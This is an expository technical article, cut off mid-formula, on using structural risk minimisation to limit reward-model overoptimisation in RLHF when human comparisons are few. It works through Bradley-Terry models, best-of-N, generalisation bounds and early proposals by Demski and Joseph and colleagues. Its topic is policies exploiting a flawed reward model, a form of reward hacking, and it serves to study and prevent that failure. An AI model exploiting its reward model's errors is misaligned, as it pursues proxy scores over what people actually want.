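# Structural risk minimisation over policy classes as a guard against reward-model overoptimisation when preference data are scarce

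## Reward models, overoptimisation and the problem of few comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, a statistical model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the system towards outputs that this model scores highly. The scores are only an estimate of what people want, so if training pushes too hard, the system produces outputs that score well but people like less. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

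Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is an older idea from the statistical learning theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A flexible learner can fit any pattern in its data, including accidental ones, so SRM allows more flexibility only when there are enough data to support it. Applied to RLHF, SRM would restrict the policies that training can produce while human judgements are few.

### From comparisons to a policy

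A policy, such as a language model, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A comparison is one human judgement of which of two responses to a prompt is better, and n is the number of comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the person prefers this second answer.

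A comparison yields a winner but no score. To get scores, most work on RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y) and only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(a person prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

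A reward model is a function that scores responses. Developers fit it to comparisons between responses, usually by taking a language model and replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number. Fitting minimises the logistic loss, which is the average over the n comparisons of −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). For a single comparison, the loss is 0.69 if the model gives both responses the same score, 0.31 if it scores the winner higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the loser higher by 1. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) treats this fit as empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the function with the lowest error on the sample. Structural risk minimisation is a correction to that procedure. The fitted score is called the proxy reward, and the true reward is what people actually want from a response.

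The second stage starts from a reference policy, typically a model that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards the high scorers. The usual objective is

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

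The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and a policy that drops half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the rest has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Training can either penalise the divergence, with a coefficient β, or cap it at a KL budget K. Liu and colleagues give the standard reason for the penalty, which is that without it the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

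Best-of-N gets a similar effect with no training at all. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The literature commonly gives its divergence from the reference policy as

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 3.6 nats for N = 100. Each tenfold increase in N adds roughly 2.3 nats, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the reference policy even when N is large. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and not an equality. With only two possible responses, each of probability one half, the real divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is the ordinary case for long answers.

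### Overoptimisation as selection on error

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising a learned proxy so far that performance on the real objective gets worse. Part of this effect is statistical.

Suppose the reference policy produces 100 candidate responses to a prompt. Their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's errors are independent draws from the same distribution, and the proxy reward is the sum of the two. Best-of-100 picks the candidate with the highest proxy reward, which averages about 3.55. The true reward of that candidate averages about 1.77. A candidate wins partly by being good and partly by having a lucky error, and with equal variances the two contribute equally. In general, a candidate with proxy reward p has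 an expected true reward of

p × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

A less accurate reward model widens the gap between proxy and true reward. If its errors have standard deviation 2, the selected candidate's proxy reward averages 5.61 and its true reward 1.12. With a perfect reward model, the true reward would average 2.51.

The fraction in the formula is always positive, so the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the true reward eventually fell, and they conclude that either the errors violate these assumptions or something else is at work. They mainly suspect that optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better among the labelled responses, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where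 it helps.

One addition to the example is enough to show such a decline. Suppose that one in every 1,000 responses from the reference policy is of a kind that appeared in none of the comparisons, with a true reward of −3 and a proxy reward of 8. Whenever the N candidates include such a response, it is selected because its proxy reward is the highest.

| N | KL from the formula (nats) | Winner's proxy reward, independent errors | Winner's true reward, independent errors | Winner's true reward with the peculiar response added |
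|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

The last column rises and then collapses because coverage is poor, where coverage means how well the labelled responses represent those that the optimised policy produces. Coverage depends partly on n. Thirty comparisons drawn from the reference policy contain 60 responses, and the chance that at least one is of the peculiar kind is about 6%, whereas 10,000 comparisons would contain about 20 such responses. But a larger n would not help if the labelled responses came from another model that never writes this way, and it does not correct labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

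### Two samples and two classes

An RLHF pipeline draws on two finite samples: the n comparisons used to fit the reward model, and the m prompts on which the policy generates responses and collects scores. Comparisons cost much more to collect than prompts because they need human labels. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note that one advantage of splitting the pipeline into stages is that the policy can keep training on unlabelled data once a reward model exists. So m can be huge while n stays small.

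Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, keep the two apart in a single bound on the gap between the policy's measured performance and its true performance. One term comes from the finite number of prompts and of responses per prompt. For a policy fixed in advance, with rewards between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty left out, their formula implies that 10,000 prompts pin down the average proxy reward to within about 0.014, with 95% confidence. A second term comes from the reward model. It is the typical size of the reward model's error on the distribution that supplied its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. For best-of-100 the factor comes to about 7, if the labelled responses came from the reference policy and repeated draws are rare. More prompts do nothing to this second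 term. (A third, smaller matter is the error from truncating the KL penalty during training.)

Many theoretical results cover only one of the two samples, comparisons or prompts, and n may denote the size of either. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the policy's distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. They assume that the true reward of every response is available, so a policy that satisfies the guarantee may still exploit a bad reward model. They describe earlier theory as bounding the error of a reward model fitted to comparisons but treating the optimisation of the policy as exact.

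Developers can also limit capacity, which is how many different patterns a class of functions or policies can fit, in two places. The reward class is the set of functions from which fitting selects a reward model, and developers can shrink it by using a smaller network or fewer features. The policy class is the set of policies from which training can select, and they can shrink it by freezing most of the model's weights or imposing a KL budget. The two classes can differ in size. For example, InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

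*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the reward class or the policy class is too small, first assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class leaves out the ideal policy, the two-stage pipeline still finds the best policy in the policy class. If the reward class leaves out the true reward, the pipeline can return a worse policy than the best one available. By this analysis, the policy class is safer to restrict, because an overly tight limit rules out only the policies it excludes.

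There is a case for limiting the reward class when comparisons are few. Shi and colleagues also constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, an estimator restricted to k features has an error of order k log d / n. Direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, has an error of at least order d / n. If ten features matter out of 4,096, the size of the internal representation in a common 7-billion-parameter model, these quantities are about 83/n and 4,096/n, ignoring constants. A well-chosen limit could therefore reduce the error substantially when n is small, at least where the true reward is that simple.

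Restricting the reward class may also restrict the policies that training can reach, even when the policy class is unchanged. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, for many tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one. On their account, fitting then finds a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models.

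### Where comparisons are scarce

Comparisons are plentiful for general-purpose assistants. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that *HH-RLHF*, a widely used public dataset, has 115,396 human-labelled pairs in its helpfulness part alone. Comparisons are scarce when an expert or one particular person has to make them.

Medicine is one field where comparisons are scarce. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, ran a website on which clinicians put their own questions to two language models and chose the better answer. Between early March and 1 November 2025, the site collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, an average of about 4.4 each. The site exists to rank models, not to train them, but the count is a fair indication of how slowly such judgements accumulate. It is below the roughly 2,000 comparisons that the reward models of Gao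 and colleagues needed before they did much better than chance. Some comparisons are also less informative than others, and *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they examined.

Adapting a system to one person involves far fewer comparisons. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, used 25 labelled pairs for each user known during training and 12 for each new user in their test on real chatbot conversations. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allowed 50 pairs per new user on a summarisation task. *P-GenRM* (2026) used three, because accuracy rose from 60% with one pair to 73% with three and did not improve with a fourth.

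Methods that work with three comparisons per person, or with 25, learn most of the reward model from many people and fit only a small part of it to the individual. In Barreto and colleagues' design, a new user's comparisons set only the weights on a list of shared features. In a version with 32 features, 30 comparisons were enough for a useful fit to simulated users. With ten comparisons, this version predicted the users' choices about 70% of the time, while alternatives with more parameters to adjust did poorly. Limiting what is fitted to each user is already a form of capacity control, applied to the reward class.

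However, a reward model that is accurate on held-out comparisons can still fail under optimisation. In the table above, a test on ordinary responses would almost never have found the peculiar one, but best-of-1,000 finds it more than half the time. Stopping at N = 100 avoids the collapse without improving the reward model, because it limits how far the policy can exploit the model's errors. That limit is easy to choose when the true rewards are known, but in practice a developer knows n and very little about where the errors lie. Can limiting the policy class in proportion to n prevent overoptimisation?

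## The mathematics of structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out structural risk minimisation in a 1974 book on pattern recognition, where the task is to learn a rule from labelled examples. Their argument holds whatever the rules do, so it applies both to a reward model that predicts which response a person prefers and to a policy that gives one of the two responses a higher probability. It limits how far the error on new comparisons can exceed the error on the n comparisons in the sample, given the capacity of the class of reward models or policies.

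### Why a low training error can mislead

A policy is wrong on a comparison if it gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Its training error is the fraction of the n comparisons on which it is wrong, and its true error is the probability that it is wrong on a new comparison from the same source. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the policy with the lowest training error, and it works only if that policy also has a low true error.

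Suppose a class holds 1,000 policies that rank responses at random, independently of one another, so each has a true error of 0.5. On 20 comparisons, a given policy has about a 0.13% chance of getting 17 or more right, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 72%. A developer who picks that policy sees a training error of 0.15 or less, even though the policy is no better than chance. With a million such policies, the chance that at least one gets all 20 right is 61%. More data narrows the gap between training error and true error, but slowly. On 200 comparisons, the best of the 1,000 still has a training error of about 0.39 on average.

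Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives the exact condition under which the procedure is sound. As n grows, the training error must approach the true error for all functions in the class at once, not just for each function separately. The bounds below measure how fast this happens.

### The bound for a finite class

Hoeffding's inequality covers a single policy that the developer fixed before seeing the comparisons:

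P(true error > training error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

For n = 200 and ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.018. Now take a class H with |H| policies. The chance that at least one of them breaks the limit is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is |H| e^(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the result: with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in H satisfies

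true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Because the inequality holds for all the policies together, it also holds for whichever one the developer picks after looking at the data. The square root is the capacity penalty. For the 1,000 random policies and δ = 0.05, it is 0.50 with 20 comparisons and 0.16 with 200. The upper limits on the true error are then about 0.65 and 0.54, both above 0.5, so neither of the misleadingly low training errors would have justified believing that the policy does better than chance.

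The penalty depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand policies to a million raises it from 0.16 to 0.20 at n = 200. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A reward model with adjustable weights belongs to an infinite class, for which ln|H| is useless. But the class can produce at most 2^n patterns of choices on n comparisons, and many settings of the weights produce the same pattern. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension h is the largest number of comparisons on which the class can produce all 2^h possible patterns.

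A linear reward scores a response by a weighted sum of d features, and its predictions on comparisons have VC dimension d. Vapnik's figure for linear rules is d + 1 because those rules also have an adjustable threshold, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. When the number of comparisons n exceeds the VC dimension h, the number of possible prediction patterns is at most (en/h)^h for a given class. With ten features and 200 comparisons, this bound is about 2 × 10^17, out of 1.6 × 10^60 patterns for an unrestricted class.

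Counting patterns in place of functions leads to Vapnik's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in the class,

true error ≤ training error + √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The penalty depends mainly on the ratio of n to h. For ten features and δ = 0.05, it is 0.50 at n = 200 and 0.19 at n = 2,000. If h is as large as n, the bound gives no guarantee even when the training error is zero.

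The penalty is large partly because the formula has to hold for every distribution of comparisons, including the least favourable. In *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi observe that such bounds may be too conservative for the distribution at hand, and study penalties computed from the data instead.

### Rademacher complexity

The most widely used of these penalties measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Write z₁, …, zₙ for the comparisons in the sample and σ₁, …, σₙ for independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F is

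R̂(F) = average over the signs of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) uses a definition with an absolute value and an extra factor of 2. For policies, let f be +1 if the policy prefers the response shown first and −1 otherwise. The signs are then equivalent to random labels assigned by coin toss, and the complexity is 1 minus twice the average, over such labels, of the lowest training error in the class. A single policy has complexity 0. At n = 200, a class containing a policy and its exact opposite has complexity 0.06, and the 1,000 random policies have about 0.23. A class that can match any set of labels has complexity 1.

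For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

true loss ≤ training loss + 2R + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where R is the complexity of the losses, averaged over samples. When the loss is simply right or wrong, 2R equals the complexity of the choices themselves. So if a class gets down to an error of 0.3 on coin-toss labels, its penalty is about 0.4 plus the last term.

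The proof uses symmetrisation to bound the largest gap between true loss and training loss in the class. Replacing one comparison in the sample changes this gap by at most 1/n, so the gap stays close to its average, and the last term of the bound covers the deviation. To bound the average, the proof replaces the true loss with the loss on a second sample of n fresh comparisons. The gap is then an average of differences, each between the loss on a fresh comparison and the loss on an original one. Both comparisons come from the same distribution, so swapping them reverses the sign of their difference without changing the average gap. The proof can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign. Separating the two samples then gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2.

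In principle, a developer can measure this penalty by swapping winner and loser at random across the dataset and refitting. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that when n is large, the result from one random set of swaps is close to the average over all of them. However, the penalty depends on the best possible fit to the random labels, which is hard to compute for most classes of interest. A neural network large enough to memorise random labels would get the maximum penalty, though other bounds may still apply to it.

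### The bound for reward models fitted to comparisons

Reward models are trained to minimise the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the winner's score minus the loser's. The slope of this loss lies between −1 and 0, so the loss is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than u does. By the contraction lemma, applying a 1-Lipschitz function to every member of a class cannot increase the class's Rademacher complexity. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most that of the reward differences.

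For a linear reward these differences are easy to handle. Let xᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's features in comparison i, so that the difference in reward is w · xᵢ. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most W and every xᵢ has length at most B. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so

R̂ = (W/n) × average length of Σ σᵢxᵢ ≤ (W/n) × √(Σ |xᵢ|²) ≤ WB/√n.

The middle step holds because the average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, and the cross terms in the square average to zero over the random signs.

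With W = 2, B = 1 and 200 comparisons, the complexity is at most 0.14. Such a model can express a reward difference of at most 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence in a preference. Its loss varies over a range of exactly 2, and the last term of the bound has to be multiplied by that range. For δ = 0.05, the whole penalty is then 0.46 at n = 200 and 0.14 at n = 2,000. If every true difference in reward were exactly 2, the true reward would have a loss of 0.37. Adding the penalty gives 0.82 at n = 200, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that scores all responses alike, so the bound does not guarantee that the model has learned anything. At n = 2,000 the total is 0.51, which is low enough to guarantee that it has learned something.

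This bound gives the same penalty for ten features as for 4,096 if W and B are the same, whereas the VC penalty grows with every feature added. Capacity here is the length of the weight vector, which a developer can restrict without removing any features. Barreto and colleagues use the same contraction step for logistic models of preference.

### Choosing among nested classes

None of these bounds settles how large the class should be. A small class has a small penalty but may contain no good policy, and a large class has the reverse problem. SRM resolves the conflict in four steps:

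1. Before seeing the comparisons, fix a sequence of nested classes H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ H₃ and so on, each containing the one before.
2. Divide δ among the classes, so that the shares δ₁, δ₂, … add up to no more than δ.
3. In each class, find the policy with the lowest training error.
4. Choose the policy for which training error plus penalty is lowest, computing each class's penalty with its own share of δ.

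Vapnik calls this sum the guaranteed risk. The union bound again implies that the limits for all the classes hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the limit for the chosen policy is valid even though the data determined the choice.

Suppose four classes contain 10, 10³, 10⁶ and 10¹² policies, and their lowest training errors are 0.30, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.14. If we divide δ = 0.05 equally, each class gets 0.0125 and its penalty is √((ln|H| + 4.38) / (2n)).

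| Policies in the class | Training error | Penalty, n = 200 | Sum, n = 200 | Penalty, n = 2,000 | Sum, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 10³ | 0.22 | 0.17 | **0.39** | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 10⁶ | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 10¹² | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.09 | **0.23** |

With 200 comparisons SRM picks the class of 1,000 policies, although the largest class fits the data much better. With 2,000 comparisons and the same training errors it picks the largest. The change comes at about 410 comparisons, and the class of a million never wins. (In practice the training errors in the large classes would rise somewhat with n, because accidental fits become rarer.)

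SRM picks the class of ten when there are fewer than about 47 comparisons, but no class in the example has a guarantee better than a coin toss (a sum below 0.5) until n passes 72. The choice is also sensitive to the constants in the penalties. If all the penalties were half as large, the sums at n = 200 would be 0.36, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.28, and SRM would pick the class of 10¹² policies instead of the class of 1,000. Most such bounds are loose by well over a factor of two, so a valid guarantee can still lead to the wrong class.

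The shares of δ can be unequal, and must be if there are infinitely many classes. One common choice gives class k a share proportional to 1/k², which adds only a slowly growing logarithm to the penalty. Each policy can even have its own share, which is how Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) derives the minimum description length principle from SRM. A policy that takes b bits to describe, in a code fixed beforehand, gets the share δ × 2^(−b), and its penalty is √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)). At n = 200, a 10-bit description gives a penalty of 0.16 and a 40-bit description gives 0.28. A policy with a shorter description needs less data for the same penalty, which the textbook presents as a formal justification of Occam's razor.

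Nested classes can contain infinitely many functions. Vapnik gives three structures for neural networks, in which successive classes have more hidden units, a higher limit on the norm of the weight vector, or less smoothing of the input. For a convex loss, limiting the norm corresponds to weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared norm to the training loss. A stronger penalty corresponds to a smaller class, much as a larger β in the RLHF objective corresponds to a smaller KL budget.

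Vapnik also reports results on handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal database, with 9,709 training examples. A network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation had an error of 5.1%. The same architecture reached 4.1% with a special form of weight decay and 3.95% with smoothing. The error rate for people was about 2.5%. Vapnik does not explain how the experimenters set the strength of either restriction, so the gains are evidence for capacity control in general more than for the formula. A companion paper, *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, 1991), describes the method as "tuning the capacity of the classifier to the available amount of training data".

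### The oracle inequality

The guaranteed risk limits the error of the chosen policy after the fact. An oracle inequality compares the choice with what a better-informed developer could have achieved. For finite classes it takes only a few lines. Let f be the policy with the lowest true error in some class k. The chosen policy has the lowest sum of all, so its sum is no higher than the training error of f plus the penalty of class k. Since f does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its training error can exceed its true error. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, therefore,

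true error of the choice ≤ min over k of [lowest true error in class k + penalty of class k] + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The last term is 0.09 for n = 200 and δ = 0.05. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi prove a version for the expected error that covers any penalty built from a reliable estimate of error.

The developer thus gets nearly the best available balance without knowing in advance which class offers it. A developer who knew that the class of 1,000 was the right one could assign all of δ to it, but the penalty at n = 200 would be only slightly smaller, at 0.157 instead of 0.168.

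But the inequality compares SRM's choice with the lowest sum of error and penalty, which may be far above the lowest error. If the penalties greatly exceed the actual overfitting, SRM will keep choosing classes that are too small, and the inequality will still hold. Statisticians debated this problem in an exchange over penalties based on a refined, "local" form of Rademacher complexity. According to Koltchinskii's *Rejoinder* (2007), Blanchard and Massart stressed serious practical difficulties with penalties. Koltchinskii replied that the constants would not remain prohibitively large forever.

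### What the proofs assume

Hoeffding's inequality and symmetrisation both require the comparisons to be independent draws. Several comparisons from one person are not independent if people differ in taste. For this case, Barreto and colleagues find that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. With a fixed group of raters, some error remains no matter how many comparisons each makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, their bound is smallest when each one comes from a separately drawn rater. For the medical preferences that Wu and colleagues collected, a cautious choice of n is therefore the number of clinicians, 357, which roughly doubles every penalty.

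The bound also requires the reward model to be trained and used on the same distribution. Symmetrisation swaps comparisons in the sample with fresh ones, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged only if both come from the same distribution. A policy optimised against the reward model produces responses from a different distribution, so the bound no longer applies.

The loss must be bounded. Unlike a count of errors, the logistic loss has no upper limit. A model that scores the loser of a comparison higher by 10 incurs a loss of about 10. For linear rewards, limiting the weights and features bounds the loss. Barreto and colleagues instead cap the logarithm at a value so large that the cap makes no practical difference.

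Finally, the developer must fix the structure before seeing the data used to choose the policy. If the developer finds the random policy with 17 correct answers out of 20 and then declares a class containing only that policy, the formula with |H| = 1 gives an upper limit of 0.15 + 0.27 = 0.42 on the true error, which is actually 0.5. The developer may use other data to define the class, as when Barreto and colleagues' shared features define one for a new user.

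Even when all four assumptions hold, "true error" means disagreement with labels of the same kind as those in the sample. If labellers consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, a policy that does the same has a low true error. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a bound with a separate term for faulty labels. They used 100 labelled comparisons from simulated robot control, compared with the baseline's 2,000, and added further comparisons labelled by the reward model itself. Their bound includes a Rademacher penalty and a sampling term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The faulty-label term is the fraction of the reward model's labels that are wrong, multiplied by the largest possible loss. Neither adding comparisons with the same fraction of wrong labels nor choosing a smaller class changes this term.

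### Held-out comparisons as an alternative

Most developers choose capacity more simply. They hold out some comparisons, fit one model in each class on the rest, and keep the model with the lowest error on the held-out comparisons. Barreto and colleagues did this in their experiments, with a random split of 90% for fitting and 10% for selection.

The finite-class bound covers this method too. The candidates are now the few finalists, one from each class, and the sample is the v held-out comparisons. With four finalists and δ = 0.05,

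true error ≤ held-out error + √((ln 4 + ln 20) / (2v)).

For v = 100 the penalty is 0.15, whether a finalist came from a class of ten policies or of 10¹². In the four-class example, the held-out penalty is smaller than the SRM penalty for the class of 10¹² once the developer holds out 14% of the comparisons. This threshold is 39% for the class of 1,000 and 66% for the class of ten, and none of the three depends on n. The case for holding data out is therefore stronger for larger classes, and neural networks define very large ones.

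The two penalties correct for different errors, however. SRM adds its penalty to a training error that overfitting has made too low, so the penalty must cover the worst overfitting that the class allows. A finalist's held-out error already includes any overfitting, so its penalty only has to cover chance variation. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi show that selection on held-out data is a case of penalised selection in which the penalty is an estimate of the actual overfitting. They note the drawback that this estimate uses up data. In the example with v = 100, only 100 of the 200 comparisons remain for fitting.

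In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) describe two types of problem where any rule based only on training error and a complexity penalty must do badly on at least one, while selection on held-out data does well on both. Bartlett and Mendelson cite the work as evidence that no penalty fixed without regard to the data can be effective on every problem.

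Cross-validation wastes less data because it uses every comparison for both fitting and testing. The developer divides the comparisons into, say, five parts, holds out each part in turn and averages the five errors. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, prove guarantees for this method similar in form to the one for SRM. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) explains that the theory usually assumes stability, meaning that the fitted model changes little when the data change slightly. This condition is hard to meet when n is small, because each comparison then has a large effect on the fitted model.

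Held-out data also become less reliable with reuse. If a developer looks at the held-out errors, redesigns the classes and tests again, the new finalists depend on the held-out comparisons, and the bound for four finalists no longer applies. Under SRM, the developer likewise must not redesign the structure after seeing the data, but SRM needs no second sample that could be reused by accident.

With the 25 comparisons per person that some personalisation methods use, neither approach gives a useful guarantee. For the class of ten policies in the example, SRM would guarantee only that the error is at most 0.67. Holding out five of the 25 comparisons would give a penalty of 0.66 before any observed error is added.

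## Structural risk minimisation over policies: the proposals and their first tests

Abram Demski's short LessWrong post *Structural Risk Minimization*, dated 7 June 2015 on the mirror site GreaterWrong, proposed using structural risk minimisation (SRM) to guard against a badly specified goal. Demski wanted agents that are safe even when their objective is not quite what people want, and compared optimising such an objective too hard to overfitting. Machine learning has remedies for overfitting, such as stopping the optimisation early, and Demski asked whether the theory behind them also applies to an imperfect goal.

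### Fewer labelled decisions, less optimisation

In the post, an agent receives n moral problems, each with the correct choice between two actions, and returns a policy that makes such choices. Demski lists the possible policies as computer programs in lexicographic order, which has to mean shortest first if every program is to have a place in the list. Class i contains the first i programs, and the score of program i is the upper limit that the finite-class bound gives for its true error:

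training error + √((ln i + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

The agent chooses the program with the lowest score. It can stop searching once the penalty alone exceeds the best score so far, because training error cannot fall below zero. Suppose the best program so far is the thousandth, which gets 10% of the problems wrong, and δ = 0.05. With 200 labelled problems, its score is 0.26, and no program after about the 25 billionth can beat it. With 20 problems, its score is 0.61, and the search ends after about 92,000 programs. Demski writes that the agent "limits its own optimization power based on the amount of such knowledge", meaning knowledge of what people want. But a score of 0.61 is worse than a coin toss, so with 20 problems the agent still has no useful guarantee when it stops.

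The formula has a small flaw. SRM divides δ among the classes, whereas Demski's score uses all of δ for each one. Program i therefore has a chance of up to δ/(2i) of breaking its limit, and these bounds add up to 0.61 over the first 25 billion programs, far above the intended 0.05. Giving program i the share δ/(i(i + 1)) fixes this without abandoning the idea. The penalty for the thousandth program at n = 200 rises from 0.16 to 0.21.

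Demski was more concerned about the assumption that later problems come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which "does not really make sense". The post's other stated limitation is that the agent learns nothing after choosing a policy. The chosen program could itself learn from its environment, but Demski thought selecting such a program would take far too many labelled problems.

The post's only commenter suggested that the agent run a significance test of whether the new problems come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The test requires no labels for the new problems. If it finds a difference, the agent alerts a person and asks for labels. Otherwise the agent carries on, assuming that the distributions are similar and the old guarantee mostly holds. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics.

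That assumption is weak when labels are few. Suppose some new problems are of a kind absent from the 20 labelled ones. However many new problems the agent examines, a test at the 5% level cannot detect the difference unless this kind makes up at least 14% of them, because 20 problems drawn from the same distribution would miss a rarer kind more than 5% of the time. With 200 labelled problems, the threshold is 1.5%. The test would work better on the output of an optimised policy, because optimisation can make a rare kind of response common, as it did with the peculiar response in the earlier example.

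### From single decisions to sequences of actions

Demski's post contains no experiment. A year earlier, *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Joseph, Velez and Roy, 2014) introduced and tested an SRM-based algorithm for agents that act over many steps. The agent has a fixed set of recorded episodes, a known reward function and a class of policies supplied by the designer. It tries to maximise the return, the total reward over an episode.

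Joseph and colleagues apply classification bounds to policies by rewriting return as negative risk. In classification, risk is the average loss over random inputs. Here the random input is the whole sequence of chance disturbances during an episode, and the loss is minus the policy's return under those disturbances, so the policy with the lowest risk has the highest expected return. The bound then requires the capacity of the set of returns that the policies can produce, which depends on the environment as well as the policies. The VC dimension of this set is generally unknown, so the algorithm uses Rademacher complexity instead.

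The next problem is to estimate a policy's return from episodes that other policies generated. Joseph and colleagues use a method by Fonteneau and colleagues that stitches recorded transitions together, where a transition is a state, an action and the state that followed:

1. Start at the known initial state and compute the action that the policy would take there.
2. Find the recorded transition whose state and action are closest to this pair.
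3. Move to the state that followed in the record, and remove the transition from the data.
4. Repeat until the artificial episode is complete, then build more episodes and average their returns.

The recorded states and actions never match exactly, so the bound subtracts a term d for the mismatch. To compute d, the designer needs limits on how fast the environment's response, the reward and the policy can change between nearby states. Errors can compound over an episode. If all three limits equal 1, d multiplies a mismatch on the first of ten steps by 1,023, and one on the first of 20 steps by about a million. A mismatch of 0.01 at the start of a ten-step episode could therefore lower the guaranteed return by about 10 units.

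For N episodes whose returns lie between A and B, the full bound has the form

true return ≥ stitched estimate − d − 2(B − A)√(ln(1/δ) / (2N)) − capacity penalty.

For the nested classes, Joseph and colleagues use policies that compute an action as a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped functions of the state:

action(s) = Σ φᵢ exp(−c(s − sᵢ)²).

Class k contains the policies whose weights φᵢ all lie between −l_k and l_k, and a higher limit l_k allows stronger actions. Within each class, the algorithm finds the policy with the highest stitched estimate minus d. It then chooses the class with the highest bound.

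### A complexity bound in the wrong direction

For the bound to hold, the capacity penalty must be at least as large as the theory requires. The agent cannot compute the Rademacher complexity directly, because it does not observe the returns that each policy would really have earned. It therefore needs an upper limit on the complexity that it can compute from the stitched estimates. Joseph and colleagues derive a lower limit instead:

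complexity ≥ −2 + average over random signs of [max over policies of (2/Ñ) |Σ σₙ × (stitched estimate − d − sampling term)|],

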